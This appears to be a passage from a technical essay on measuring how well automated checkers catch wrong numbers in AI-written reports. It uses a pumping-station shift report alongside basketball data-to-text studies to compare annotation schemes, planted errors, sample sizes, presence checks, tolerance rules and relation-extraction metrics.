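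The data rule seems better for plant reports. If pump B's flow meter is offline and the model writes "96 m³/h", the figure may be correct by chance, but the model had no data to support it, and figures produced this way will eventually be wrong. Where annotators know that an instrument was faulty, they can record that separately, so that a bad reading repeated in the report isn't counted as a model error.

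### One wrong name or three wrong numbers

Suppose a report gives pump B a mean pressure of 6.2 bar, a mean bearing temperature of 64.0 °C and a mean flow of 118 m³/h, but all three values belong to pump A. Under Thomson and Reiter's rule of making the fewest corrections, the report has one wrong name and no wrong numbers. An annotator who judges each number separately would count three misattributed numbers.

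When a sentence gives three values under the wrong name, the test set can list three wrong numbers or one wrong name, and the choice can reverse a checker's score. A checker that flags all three values has perfect error recall under the first listing, but under the second it has missed the only error and raised three false flags. Thomson and Reiter had this problem when they tested an automatic metric that tended to report several wrong numbers where their list had one wrong name. They matched such cases by hand and gave the metric credit.

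Sometimes two corrections are equally short, as with the pump and the temperature in claim 2. Thomson and Reiter (2021) told annotators to mark a name error rather than a number error in such cases, so claim 2 would not count as a wrong number. Garneau and Lamontagne (2021) worked from the same guidelines, but their paper, *Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy*, puts number errors first in the order of preference.

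Finding the shortest correction can also be hard. One basketball story credited a long string of statistics to "Dwyane Dragic", a player who doesn't exist. Two annotators changed the name to Goran Dragic and found seven errors in the sentence. The third changed it to Lou Williams, which required fewer changes to names and words but more to numbers, and found nine.

A test set for numeric claims can avoid these problems if annotators judge every number separately and mark it wrong whenever the claim as written is false, whether they would fix the claim by changing the number or another part of it. They should also note which wrong numbers came from the same swap, because a checker will tend to catch or miss those together.

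### Four labels for each number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues judged numbers one at a time, using four labels.

| Label | Meaning | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result gives this value for the quantity described | Claim 1 |
| Wrong source | The value is in the files, but every entry containing it describes something else, such as another run or another statistic | Claims 2 and 3 |
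| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | Claim 4 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | An alarm limit |

Claims 5 and 6, the combined flow of 214 m³/h and the 29% difference in pressure, are correct, but neither number is in the table, so an annotator following the definitions would label them "not found". The scheme needs a fifth label for correctly derived numbers.

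It also helps to record which field is wrong. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) had labels for whether the sources supported a claim, but not for how a claim had gone wrong. An investment practitioner had to read memos closely against their sources to find patterns such as events from outside the reporting period and growth figures with the wrong sign or size.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed annotators each number in its context, with the three best-matching entries from the files. Reviewing three entries is much quicker than searching a whole folder. Annotators could open other files but never saw the checker's verdict. However, the three entries came from the checker's own matching, so annotators may have been more likely to miss a source that the checker had also missed.

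Two annotators labeled the same 48 claims and agreed on 45 of them, or 93.8%. Chance alone would have produced about 43% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.89. Before this calculation, the first annotator changed four labels because a review done with an AI assistant found that they broke the written rules. Without those changes, kappa was 0.75. The second annotator had already chosen the revised label in all four cases, so 0.89 is probably a fair measure of how well the rules work when people follow them.

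The first annotator agreed less well with their own earlier labels. When they relabeled 20 claims from the development sample without seeing the original labels, they chose the same label for 15, a kappa of 0.56. All the changes were toward "wrong source", which suggests that the original labels were too generous and that the sample contains more errors than the published count. One likely reason is that the researchers were still working out the rules when they labeled that sample. The same could happen at a plant, so it should relabel its first batch once the rules have settled. Otherwise a checker that correctly flags a mislabeled number will seem to have raised a false alarm.

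Software had already picked out each number for the agent papers' annotators, whereas the basketball annotators had to find the errors in running text. The kappas of 0.89 and 0.79 therefore don't show that the agent papers had better annotators.

### The 2021 shared task and the Laval hybrid

A labeled test set lets researchers compare different checkers on the same errors. For the 2021 competition, Thomson and Reiter had the same three annotators mark 90 stories. Entrants received 60 for training, and the organisers held back the other 30 until everyone had submitted, so nobody could tune a checker to the test. Each entry had to list the mistakes in a story, with the position and category of each. Thomson and Reiter scored each entry's recall and precision against their own list of 622 mistakes.

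The best of the four teams, Garneau and Lamontagne of Laval University, used software that paired each number with each name in the same sentence and looked for a matching row and column in the game's statistics. If it found no match, it marked the number as a possible error. Trained classifiers marked suspicious words. One annotator then reviewed each story on a web page, accepting or changing the marks and adding others.

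| Stories | Errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 training stories, annotated first | All | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| | Numbers | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 30 test stories, annotated second | All | 0.841 | 0.879 |
| | Numbers | 0.862 | 0.881 |

Each story took 10 to 15 minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for each of three people under the full protocol. The software's accuracy was similar on both sets of stories, so it doesn't explain the improvement, which Garneau and Lamontagne attribute to learning. Their annotator, who was not a native English speaker and knew little about basketball, needed several stories to understand that "led the bench" refers to players who did not start the game.

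Nobody annotated the same stories without the marks, so we don't know how much the software helped. The result is still encouraging for a plant with one engineer to spare, provided that the engineer practises first. But the plant shouldn't make the marks with the checker it wants to test. The engineer is more likely to miss an error that the checker has missed, and leaving such errors out of the test set would make the checker's recall look better than it is.

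### Planting errors

Researchers often plant errors instead of looking for them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate, and that they vary from model to model. An engineer starts with reports whose numbers are all known to be correct and has a program change one claim at a time.

| Planted error | What the program does | Result |
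|---|---|---|
| Channel | Uses the same statistic from the other pump | Pump A's flow averaged 96 m³/h |
| Statistic | Uses another statistic from the same channel | Pump A's bearing temperature averaged 71.4 °C |
| Time window | Uses the value from a neighboring period | Pump A's flow averaged 112 m³/h, if that was the previous shift's mean |
| Unit | Keeps the digits and changes the unit | Pump B's discharge pressure averaged 4.8 psi |
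| Scale | Moves the decimal point | Pump B's discharge pressure averaged 48 bar |
| Invented value | Draws a plausible value that is not in the data | Pump B's flow averaged 91 m³/h |

Other fields use similar methods. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a "numeric neighbor trap", which replaces one year's figure with the next year's. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* plants seven classes of error, including unit shifts, swapped labels and values drawn from a property's usual range, and reports recall for each class. Separate recall figures are useful because a checker can miss a particular class of error. In that study, a test of whether values were physically plausible raised no false alarms but caught only 38% of unit errors, because the rest still gave plausible values.

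The program should look up every altered claim, because some will still be true. For example, changing both the pump and the statistic in "Pump A's bearing temperature averaged 64.0 °C" could give "Pump B's bearing temperature peaked at 64.0 °C", which is also true. Other changes may be impossible to detect. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark of altered financial statements, confirmed that each of its 1,942 planted errors changed exactly one item, but excluded 119 because a reader could not have told the altered statement from a clean one.

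A planted error can also be too easy to find. If the program changes pump A's flow to 96 m³/h but leaves the combined flow at 214 m³/h, the pump flows no longer add up to the total, and a checker could notice without consulting the data. Recalculating the total removes this clue but makes the total wrong too, so the test set must list both errors.

The test set also needs unaltered reports, to measure how often the checker raises false alarms. The suite in *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has all three useful kinds of case, though for a different task, checking the mathematical models that AI systems write for planning problems. It contains 484 clean cases, 1,266 with planted errors and 6,292 real AI outputs that experts labeled.

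Researchers can also take a middle way, which Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call "semi-natural", by changing the conditions so that the model makes more errors of its own. Deleting cells from the pumping station's table, as suggested earlier, would do this. The model would produce the wording and the numbers, but the test set would contain an unusually large share of invented values.

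### Why recall on planted errors can be too high

Models can be much better at finding planted errors than real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested whether models could find the exact wrong words in long descriptions of images, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. Iwamoto and colleagues also found a substantial gap between results on planted errors and on 147 real newspaper corrections, some of which depended on background knowledge missing from the text.

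Training a model on planted errors can widen the gap between how well it detects planted errors and how well it detects real ones. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), models trained this way did very well on new planted errors, but on real errors in one set of news summaries they did little better than always giving the most common answer.

A checker that looks numbers up in a table should be less affected than these models, because it performs the same lookup however the error arose. It still has to work out what each number is supposed to measure, which is easier with planted errors because they usually appear in clear sentences that state every field. A sentence in a real report might be "The pump ran warmer toward evening, near 70", and the checker would have to infer the channel, the statistic and the time window.

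The mix of errors in the test set also affects measured recall. Suppose a checker catches 100% of unit errors, 95% of channel swaps and 60% of wrong time windows. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 85%. If 60% of the model's real errors are wrong time windows, 30% are channel swaps and 10% are unit errors, its recall falls to about 75%. A plant that has labeled even a modest number of real errors can reweight its results this way, but reweighting doesn't correct for real time-window errors being harder to spot than planted ones.

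Planted errors are more dependable for comparing checkers than for predicting their scores on real errors. In *DetailVerifyBench*, the models ranked in much the same order on planted and real errors, although their scores on the two differed widely.

### How many errors are enough

Test sets of known errors are often small. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system that checks AI-written reports on diabetes risk. Its rule-based checks caught all 12 planted errors and flagged none of 12 clean cases. Shueh and colleagues warn that these cases don't reflect the errors or error rates of real clinical use. Also, only three of the planted errors tested the check that compares numbers with the patient's record. A check that catches half of all errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

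The usual formula for the number of errors needed is

n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / d²

where R is the expected recall, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a recall of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140 errors. How many numbers people must check to find 140 errors depends on the model's error rate.

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Numbers to check |
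|---|---|
| One in three | 420 |
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 2% | 7,000 |
| 1% | 14,000 |

At six numbers per report and three reports a day, the pumping station would take more than a year to produce 7,000 numbers. The 2021 competition needed only 30 test stories because its writing systems made about 20 errors in each. When errors are rare, even a large annotation effort finds few. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews of scientific papers with the papers and found 20 hallucinations. A recall of 0.90 measured on 20 errors has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

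The formula also assumes that the checker catches or misses each error independently. If the errors came in groups of three, each group caused by one swapped pump name, and the checker always caught or missed a whole group, 140 errors would give only as much information as about 47 independent ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues allowed for this kind of grouping by treating each paper as a unit when they calculated margins of error.

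Choosing which numbers to check can save labeling work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues oversampled certified numbers and then reweighted, and a plant could measure error recall in a similar way. Suppose a checker flags 250 of 10,000 numbers, and engineers find that 150 of those are wrong. They then check a random 1,000 of the 9,750 unflagged numbers and find 5 errors. Each of those errors represents 9.75 unflagged numbers, so the checker missed about 49 errors and its recall is about 75% (150 of 199). The engineers check 1,250 numbers instead of 10,000, but the estimate depends heavily on those 5 errors, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 90%.

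## Looking for each number in the data

The simplest checker to run on such a test set is a presence check, which flags each reported value that doesn't occur anywhere in the data. It extracts the numbers from the report, sets aside those that aren't measurements, converts units and searches the data for the remaining values.

### Finding the numbers

A report can give the same quantity as "96", "ninety-six" or "9.6 × 10¹", and the same share as "25%", "0.25" or "a quarter". The program has to turn all of these into ordinary decimals, in tables as well as in sentences. It can't skip numbers written as words, because many of the number errors in the basketball stories were in that form.

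Some numbers are hard for software to read even when they are written in digits. *Mining Measured Information from Text* (2015) describes rules for handling the comma in 10,000, error ranges such as 1.3999 ± 0.003, and exponents that lose their raised position when software copies text out of a document. Without the raised position, 1.23 × 10⁵ becomes 1.23 × 105, which is about 129 instead of 123,000. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) presents a tool that checks numbers as an AI agent types them into a research paper. In one set of tests, 35 of the agents' new numbers failed the check, and in 12 of those cases the tool had misread the typesetting, for example a thousands separator or a minus sign.

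*CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) measures how well programs find numbers, using 590 sentences from news articles in which the team marked 904 quantities. It compares the team's own rule-based program with three older ones and with GPT-3, an early large language model. In the table, "correct" is the share of a program's extractions that were right, and "found" is the share of the marked quantities that it extracted correctly.

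| Program | Value: correct | Value: found | Value and unit: correct | Value and unit: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQE | 92.0% | 91.9% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3 | 72.1% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 57.9% |
| Quantulum3 | 65.0% | 83.3% | 42.1% | 53.9% |
| Recognizers-Text | 59.7% | 82.2% | 29.6% | 40.7% |
| Illinois Quantifier | 50.6% | 66.0% | 32.8% | 42.8% |

A checker can't flag a wrong number that the extraction step missed, and a misread number will often raise a false alarm. Even with CQE, about one news quantity in twelve would be missed or misread before the comparison began. Plant reports use far fewer units and sentence patterns than news does, so a program written for them should do better. A current language model would presumably do much better than GPT-3, but it could introduce the same kind of errors the checker is meant to catch, since many of the "values" that GPT-3 extracted weren't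 numbers.

### Setting aside numbers that aren't measurements

The sentence "At 14:00, pump 2 tripped on alarm 104" contains a time, an equipment number and an alarm code, but no measurement. CQE removes dates and phone numbers by their pattern, and has other rules to avoid treating "S&P 500" or "iPhone 11" as quantities. For a plant's reports, the program would also need a list of the plant's equipment names and alarm codes. Settings are harder to recognise because a setpoint of 6.0 bar is written the same way as a reading of 6.0 bar. The program has to use nearby words such as "limit" or "set to" to identify a setting, and can then compare the number with the stored settings instead of the readings.

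Dropping all whole numbers, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did, would lose claims 4 and 5. Nguyen and Bagci's tool ignores only bare whole numbers below 10. The pumping station could instead keep every number that has a unit or a percent sign, which retains all six claims.

The data also need filtering. While labeling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed that their program was counting a rendered copy of each agent's paper as evidence for the numbers in that paper. They removed these copies, along with the agents' notes and code. The same error could occur at a plant that stores its shift reports with its logs, where an invented flow figure in today's report could be accepted because it also appeared in yesterday's.

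### Converting units

Suppose the report gives pump A's mean pressure as 90 psi. The table has 6.2 bar, which is 89.9 psi, so the claim is correct, but a program that compares only digits will flag it. The same program will pass "4.8 psi" for pump B because the table contains 4.8, even though that value is in bar. Converting units before comparing fixes both errors. Converting the table's value into the report's unit is easiest, because the reported number keeps its decimal places, which show its intended precision.

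CQE recognises 531 units under their various names and symbols but doesn't convert between them, so an engineer would have to add the conversion factors. For temperatures, the conversion also depends on whether the number is a reading or a change, since a reading of 5 °C is 278 K but a rise of 5 °C is a rise of 5 K.

Some checkers skip the conversion and accept a number that is off by a factor of 1,000. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions about US company filings, where some tables are in dollars and others in thousands of dollars. Its value check deliberately ignores scale because a separate check covers units, so it passed a claim of "$0.54 million" for a balance that the filing gives as $542. In a plant, such a check would pass a flow of 118 litres per hour for a pump that delivers 118 cubic metres per hour, unless a second check compared the units.

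### The tolerance rule

Reports usually round their numbers. If the plant's database holds a mean pressure of 6.1837 bar, "6.2 bar" is a correct way to report it. The usual rule for a reported number x, written with d decimals, is that it matches a data value a if

|x − a| ≤ ½ · 10^(−d)

The right-hand side is half a unit in the last decimal place. For 6.2, d is 1 and the tolerance is 0.05, so any value from 6.15 to 6.25 matches. For 118, d is 0 and the tolerance is 0.5. The tolerance depends on how many decimal places the model writes. If it writes 6.20, which implies more precision, the data value must lie between 6.195 and 6.205.

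Klymenko applies this rule to alarm explanations. Alfaqeeh and colleagues apply it to research papers, but they widen the tolerance by one part in a billion because computers store most decimals only approximately. When the report gives a percentage, they also try each data value multiplied by 100, so that 8.04% matches a stored 0.0804.

The rule flags careless rounding. One of the agents that Nguyen and Bagci studied printed 15.1 where the data gave 15.04, and the difference of 0.06 is just over the limit. The rule also flags "about 120 m³/h" for pump A's 118, because it treats 120 as accurate to the nearest whole number. A program could treat a final zero as a sign of rounding to the nearest ten, but then a precise claim of 120 would match anything from 115 to 125.

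Other checkers use different tolerances. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a number passes only if its text exactly matches a string from the source data, so "6.20 bar" would fail against "6.2 bar". *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) allows a 1% difference and replaces any table entry that fails with dashes. For 6.2 bar, a 1% tolerance is close to the half-unit rule, but for 71.4 °C it accepts anything from about 70.7 to 72.1. It is also too strict near zero, where 1% of the value is almost nothing. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore combines the two kinds of tolerance. It compares results in relative terms by default, but where the target's precision is known, it also accepts a difference of up to half a unit in the last decimal place.

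*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) uses a looser search. A language model copies solar cell measurements out of papers, and a program then looks for each value in the original paper. An efficiency of 21.3% passes if the paper contains 21.3, 21.30, 0.213 or 21%. Accepting 21% is risky because, if the paper contains only that figure, the model must have got the extra 0.3 from somewhere else. The half-unit rule would flag this error.

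### Running the check on the pump report

The pumping station's table has ten cells, and the check compares each claim with those in the same unit.

| | Reported number | Match in the table | Result | Right verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 bar | Pump A's mean pressure | Pass | Yes |
| 2 | 71.4 °C | Pump A's maximum temperature | Pass | No, the claim is about pump B |
| 3 | 64.0 °C | Pump A's mean and pump B's maximum | Pass | No, the claim is about pump A's maximum |
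| 4 | 104 m³/h | None | Flag | Yes |
| 5 | 214 m³/h | None | Flag | No, this is a correct sum |
| 6 | 29% | None | Flag | No, this is a correct ratio |

The check catches one of the three errors, and two of its three flags are false alarms. Only one of the three claims it passes is correct. An operator who trusted the result would doubt two correct numbers and believe two temperatures that would send someone to the wrong machine.

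The check can't detect that 71.4 belongs to the other pump, or that 214 is 118 plus 96. None of its mistakes on this report come from rounding or units. A program that recalculates sums and percentages can confirm claims 5 and 6, but it doesn't help with claims 2 and 3.

### Matches by chance

Claim 4 fails the check because the table happens not to contain 104. With more data, a wrong number is more likely to match a value in it.

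Suppose flows are whole numbers from 80 to 129, which gives 50 possible values, and all 50 are equally likely. A wrong value then has a 1 in 50 chance of matching any one unrelated entry and a 0.98 chance of missing it. If there are ten entries and they are independent of one another, the chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18

or 18%. With the 480 readings that one channel produces in an eight-hour shift, it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸⁰, or about 99.99%. The pumping station's table has only two flows in it, and two entries would give a chance of 4%.

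A looser tolerance also makes chance matches more likely. If the check allowed a 1% difference, 104 would match 103, 104 or 105. Each entry would then have a 3 in 50 chance of matching, and the chance of at least one match among ten entries would rise from 18% to 46%. Every additional form that a program accepts, such as a value multiplied by 1,000, also makes chance matches more likely.

Real readings are not independent, because a pump's flow at 14:01 is usually close to its flow at 14:00. Suppose pump B's flow averages 96 m³/h and stays between 92 and 100 all shift. Its 480 readings then cover only nine different values. These include 8 of the 49 possible flows other than 96, so a wrong value drawn evenly from those 49 would match 16% of the time instead of almost always. The number of different values in the log therefore matters more than the number of readings. A slow start or shutdown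 can make false matches common again, because the flow passes through many values.

But the calculation also assumes that wrong values are spread evenly, and a language model is more likely to write a plausible value. If its wrong values all fall between 90 and 102, there are 12 possible wrong values, and 8 of them (67%) match a reading. A presence check is therefore most likely to pass the invented numbers that look most normal to an operator.

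### Measured results

On the agents' research papers, the presence check accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the development sample and 87% in the held-out sample. The counts for all 211 labeled results are below.

| | Unsupported | Traceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Passed | 50 | 158 | 208 |
| Total | 53 | 158 | 211 |

The check caught 3 of 53 errors, a recall of about 6%. Of the numbers that passed, 76% were traceable, compared with 75% of all the numbers, so a pass was almost no evidence that a number was traceable. The check flagged only three numbers in total, so at least three of the six that annotators labeled "not found" must have passed.

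All three flags were correct, compared with one in three for the pump report. The difference comes largely from the labels. A correct sum that the agent never saved is labeled unsupported, so flagging it counts as a success.

The researchers also tested the check on 1,351 decoys, the slightly shifted numbers mentioned earlier (such as 0.4590 in place of 0.4583), and 88% of them matched something in the files. This test needs no labels, so a plant can run it on its own data in an afternoon. Decoys can also help calibrate a better checker.

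Nguyen and Bagci ran a similar test, shifting every decimal in a paper by 2.0, or by 0.37 if the number was small. Their program was stricter than a presence check because it accepted a match only if the stored value's labels shared a word with the text around the number.

| Evidence searched | Stored values per paper | Real numbers matched | Shifted numbers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables in 20 published papers | 28 to 1,528 | 85.9% | 76.1% |
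| Files from 10 research projects | 3,217 to 579,052 | 94.8% | 91.2% |

More shifted numbers matched in the larger collections, as the calculation predicts, although the larger and smaller collections also differ in content. Even in the smaller collections, a real number was only about ten percentage points more likely to match than a wrong one.

A related version of the program also did badly on natural errors. Nguyen and Bagci had agents revise papers based on real research data and examined 300 of the numbers the agents had added or changed. Two models gave matching labels of wrong for 13 numbers and right for 193. The rest were disputed or weren't claims about results. The program caught 1 of the 13 errors and flagged 22 of the 193 correct numbers. A plain presence check with the same tolerance and data would accept every number this program accepts, so it could not have caught more errors.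 Most of the false alarms were new results the agents had correctly calculated from raw files, much like claims 5 and 6.

Searching only the cited passage can still miss misattributed numbers. Zhu and colleagues compared each number with the passage the agent cited for it, and 95 to 99% of the numbers passed, depending on the agent. Of the claims that failed any of the study's checks, 68 to 82% passed this one but failed on meaning. For example, when asked how many shares of a video game company the Point72 investment group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the cited filing, but it is the holding of one member firm, and the group held 2,854,645 shares.

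### Making the match stricter

Searching less data can reduce chance matches. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' bulk-data filter leaves out long arrays, tables with more than 200 rows and log lines with more than 10 numbers. It cut decoy matches from 87.4% to 71.7%. On the labeled results, the filtered check caught 5 of the 53 unsupported numbers, up from 3 without the filter, and still raised no false alarms.

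This didn't affect the agents' papers because they mostly report summary figures, but shift reports also mention single readings. If a report correctly gives pump A's bearing temperature as 70.9 °C at 14:36, that reading may appear only in the minute-by-minute log, and a check that doesn't search the log will flag the claim. The plant could avoid this by calculating in advance a table of every statistic and event that a report may mention, then searching only that table. This takes more work, but the model would probably also write better reports from such a table.

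Reporting more digits also makes chance matches less likely. If the report gave flows to one decimal, there would be 500 possible values in the same range instead of 50. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a match would fall from 18% to 2% for ten entries and from almost 100% to 62% for 480 readings. But operators don't need "96.3 m³/h", and the flow meter may not be accurate enough to justify it. The program could instead skip numbers with few digits, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did with one-digit values, but then nobody checks those numbers. Extra digits don't help much with the round values that people choose as settings. For example, one agent reported a training setting of 0.1000 as a result, and that number matched 24 entries in its files.

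The program can also search only the period that the sentence describes. For a claim about the last hour, it would compare the number with 60 readings instead of 480. If the readings were independent, the chance of a match would fall to 70%, or to about 10% for a claim about a five-minute period. The program has to work out the period from the text, and if it gets the period wrong, it will search the wrong readings and flag a correct number. If the model stated the wrong period, the check will usually flag the claim, which is an advantage over searching the whole shift.

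### Where a presence check is still useful

A presence check catches invented numbers best when there is little data for them to match. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant for studying new connections to a power grid. When asked how much power a point on the grid could take, the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a figure of "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulation tool. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. A check against the tool's output would have flagged any number the model gave, because there was no output to match. The same applies to the stock amounts that Li and Liu's fine-tuned models inserted into financial summaries, and to a flow that a model fills in when the meter is offline, if the value doesn't appear elsewhere in the table.

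At the pumping station, an invented flow would match one of the table's two flows about 4% of the time, so the check would catch nearly all invented flows but no misattributed ones. The share of all errors it caught would depend on how many were of each kind. If a fifth of the wrong numbers were invented and the rest misattributed, it would catch about 19% of them.

A flag means only that the number was not copied directly from this data. The number may be invented, badly rounded or correctly calculated, and the next program can try to derive it. Deleting flagged numbers automatically, as the solar-cell database does, makes sense when every value should be a direct copy. In a shift report, it would delete the total flow, which is calculated correctly. A pass should not be taken as proof that a number is reported correctly, because both misattributed temperatures pass.

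Matching works much better when the program knows which value to expect. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) replaced values in assessment reports with wrong ones, and simple pattern-based checks against the expected values detected 83% of them. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) compared the output of model-written programs with trusted answers. Of 100 mismatched outputs, 89 were real errors, 8 were correct but in a form the matching missed, and 3 came from ambiguous instructions. In the same study, a tighter tolerance removed many wrong acceptances and few correct ones. For claim 2, the program would compare 71.4 °C only with pump B's maximum of 64.0 °C, and the claim would fail.

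## Extracting what each number is said to measure

A presence check passes both of the pump report's misattributed temperatures because it doesn't use the words around them. Those words name a pump, a quantity and a statistic, which together identify one record in the table. A program that can read them can compare the reported number with the value in that record.

The reading step is a form of relation extraction, which means finding a name and a value in a text and working out how they are related. The result is a triple, such as (pump B, maximum bearing temperature, 71.4 °C). The checker uses the first two parts to find the record, then compares the recorded value with the third. The extraction may need a trained model, but the comparison follows fixed rules, so an engineer can see which record led to each flag.

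### Looking up the six claims

| | Extracted claim | Value in that record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pump A, mean discharge pressure, 6.2 bar | 6.2 bar | Certify |
| 2 | Pump B, maximum bearing temperature, 71.4 °C | 64.0 °C | Flag |
| 3 | Pump A, maximum bearing temperature, 64.0 °C | 71.4 °C | Flag |
| 4 | Pump B, mean flow, 104 m³/h | 96 m³/h | Flag |
| 5 | Both pumps, combined flow, 214 m³/h | No such record | Undecided |
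| 6 | Pump A's pressure relative to pump B's, +29% | No such record | Undecided |

The lookup catches all three errors with no false alarms, whereas the presence check catches one error and raises two false alarms. Each flag includes the expected value, so an engineer can see that claims 2 and 3 swap the two maxima. Claims 5 and 6 can't be checked without a program that can redo the arithmetic.

Adding more data weakens a presence check but not this one. Even with forty pumps in the table, the program would compare claim 2 with one cell, and the claim would pass only if pump B's maximum rounded to 71.4.

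All of this assumes that the program extracts the claims correctly. Extraction is easy here because each sentence names the pump, the quantity and the statistic in full. The research on basketball stories shows that the task is much harder with ordinary prose.

### The Relation Generation metric

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, wanted to automatically score systems that write stories from basketball statistics. They argued that extracting facts from a finished story is much easier than writing one, so a simple extractor could be used to evaluate a more complex generation system. Their data had 628 records per game across 39 types, such as a player's points or a team's wins. The metric, called Relation Generation, has four steps.

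1. Find every player, team and city in the story, and every number, including those written as words.
2. Pair each name with each number in the same sentence.
3. Have a classifier predict which of the 39 types connects the pair, or that none does.
4. Look up each resulting triple in the game's data. The score is the share of extracted triples that match.

The classifier is a group of six small neural networks. It takes as input the words of the sentence and each word's distance from the name and from the number.

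Wiseman and colleagues didn't label any training examples by hand. Instead, they matched human-written stories to the records. If a sentence contained "Tyler Johnson" and "27", and the data gave Johnson 27 points, the pair received the label "points". If no record matched, it received the label "no relation". Some pairs fit several types. Rodney McGruder had 5 rebounds and 5 assists in one game, so "McGruder" and "5" could mean either. For such pairs, the researchers trained the classifier to minimise

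−log Σ p(t | name, number)

where the sum runs over every type t that fits the records. The classifier therefore pays no penalty for choosing rebounds over assists in this sentence, and it has to learn the difference from other sentences where only one of them fits.

On stories kept out of training, the classifier was over 90% accurate, but it recovered only about 60% of the relations that the records supported, even though the stories were the same kind of text it was trained on.

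The wording of the text greatly affected the extractor's results. Wiseman and colleagues also scored stories from a simple template that gave eight statistics for each of six players in fixed wording. The extractor found about 50 correct relations in each template story, which suggests it missed few, and 99% of the relations it extracted matched the data. In each human-written story, it found about 13 correct relations, and 92% of those it extracted matched the data. A plant can take advantage of this by instructing its model to report measurements in a few fixed sentence patterns.

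### Testing it on errors that people had marked

Thomson and Reiter's 2020 annotations made it possible to test the metric on known errors. They trained an extended version that also covered the day of the game and each team's next opponent. Its recall was 0.343, the figure used as an example in the first section.

| Type of error | Marked by annotators | Caught (approximate) | Error recall | Flag precision |
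|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 63 | 0.343 | 0.571 |
| Name | 105 | 41 | 0.388 | 0.755 |

The metric missed about 120 wrong numbers, and more than two in five of the number errors it flagged were false alarms. It can't detect wrong words or misleading context because the triples it extracts contain only names and numbers.

The metric missed many errors because the story stated a fact in a form that the data lacked. One story had the Raptors "out-scoring the Heat 64-52 in the first half alone", but the data had no half-time record to compare with 64 or 52. Thomson and Reiter also describe the term "double-double", which means that a player reached ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. The systems almost always used it wrongly, but checking any single record would not reveal the error. The metric also could not catch the wrong two-game total in the earlier example.

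The training method adds to the problem because these extractors learn only from facts that are in the data, and their training includes no invented ones, as Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) point out in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*. For example, when a human writer correctly reports a half-time score, it usually matches no record, so the matching step labels it "no relation". After enough such examples, the classifier will tend to skip half-time scores whether they are right or wrong.

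The same thing could happen at the pumping station if engineers trained an extractor by matching old shift reports to a table of shift averages and maximums. Every correct statement about the last hour would get the label "no relation", and the checker would tend to ignore hourly figures. The engineers could avoid this by labeling what each sentence is about separately from whether its value is right. Sentences generated from templates would come with those labels, although real reports are more varied.

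### How a system can score 90% and still be full of errors

The newest of the three basketball systems had a published Relation Generation score above 90%. When annotators read seven of its stories, they found an average of 15 errors per story, including 6 wrong numbers and 4 wrong names.

Both results can be true because the score covers only the claims that the extractor reads. Suppose a report contains 40 numbers and the extractor reads only the 20 in plain sentences, such as "Pump A's flow averaged 118 m³/h". If 18 match the data, the score is 90%. The other 20 are in harder sentences, about the last hour or the difference between two pumps, and 8 of them are wrong. The report then has 10 wrong numbers, but the score reflects only 2 of them. A writing system could raise its score by improving only its plain sentences.

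The human-written stories also scored roughly in the low nineties. Some of the mismatches in those stories were probably real mistakes, since Thomson and colleagues found more errors by human writers than they expected. Others probably came from misread sentences, and the score doesn't distinguish these from real mistakes.

The metric is easier to defend for comparing systems, its original purpose. Wiseman and colleagues had people count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from several systems, and the counts broadly agreed with the metric. But an operator needs to know which number in tonight's report is wrong. A plant that uses an extractor should at least publish the extractor's score alongside its coverage, the share of the report's measurements that it turned into complete claims. In the example above, coverage of 50% would show that the score of 90% describes only half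 of the report's measurements.

### Three extractors in the 2021 competition

Three of the automatic entries in the 2021 competition relied on finding the right record for each number. Their results on the 30 test stories are below.

| Entry | Numbers: error recall | Numbers: flag precision | Names: error recall | Names: flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL) | 0.696 | 0.419 | 0.358 | 0.974 |
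| Laval, automatic part | 0.442 | 0.351 | 0.594 | 0.787 |
| Eurecom | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0 | None raised |

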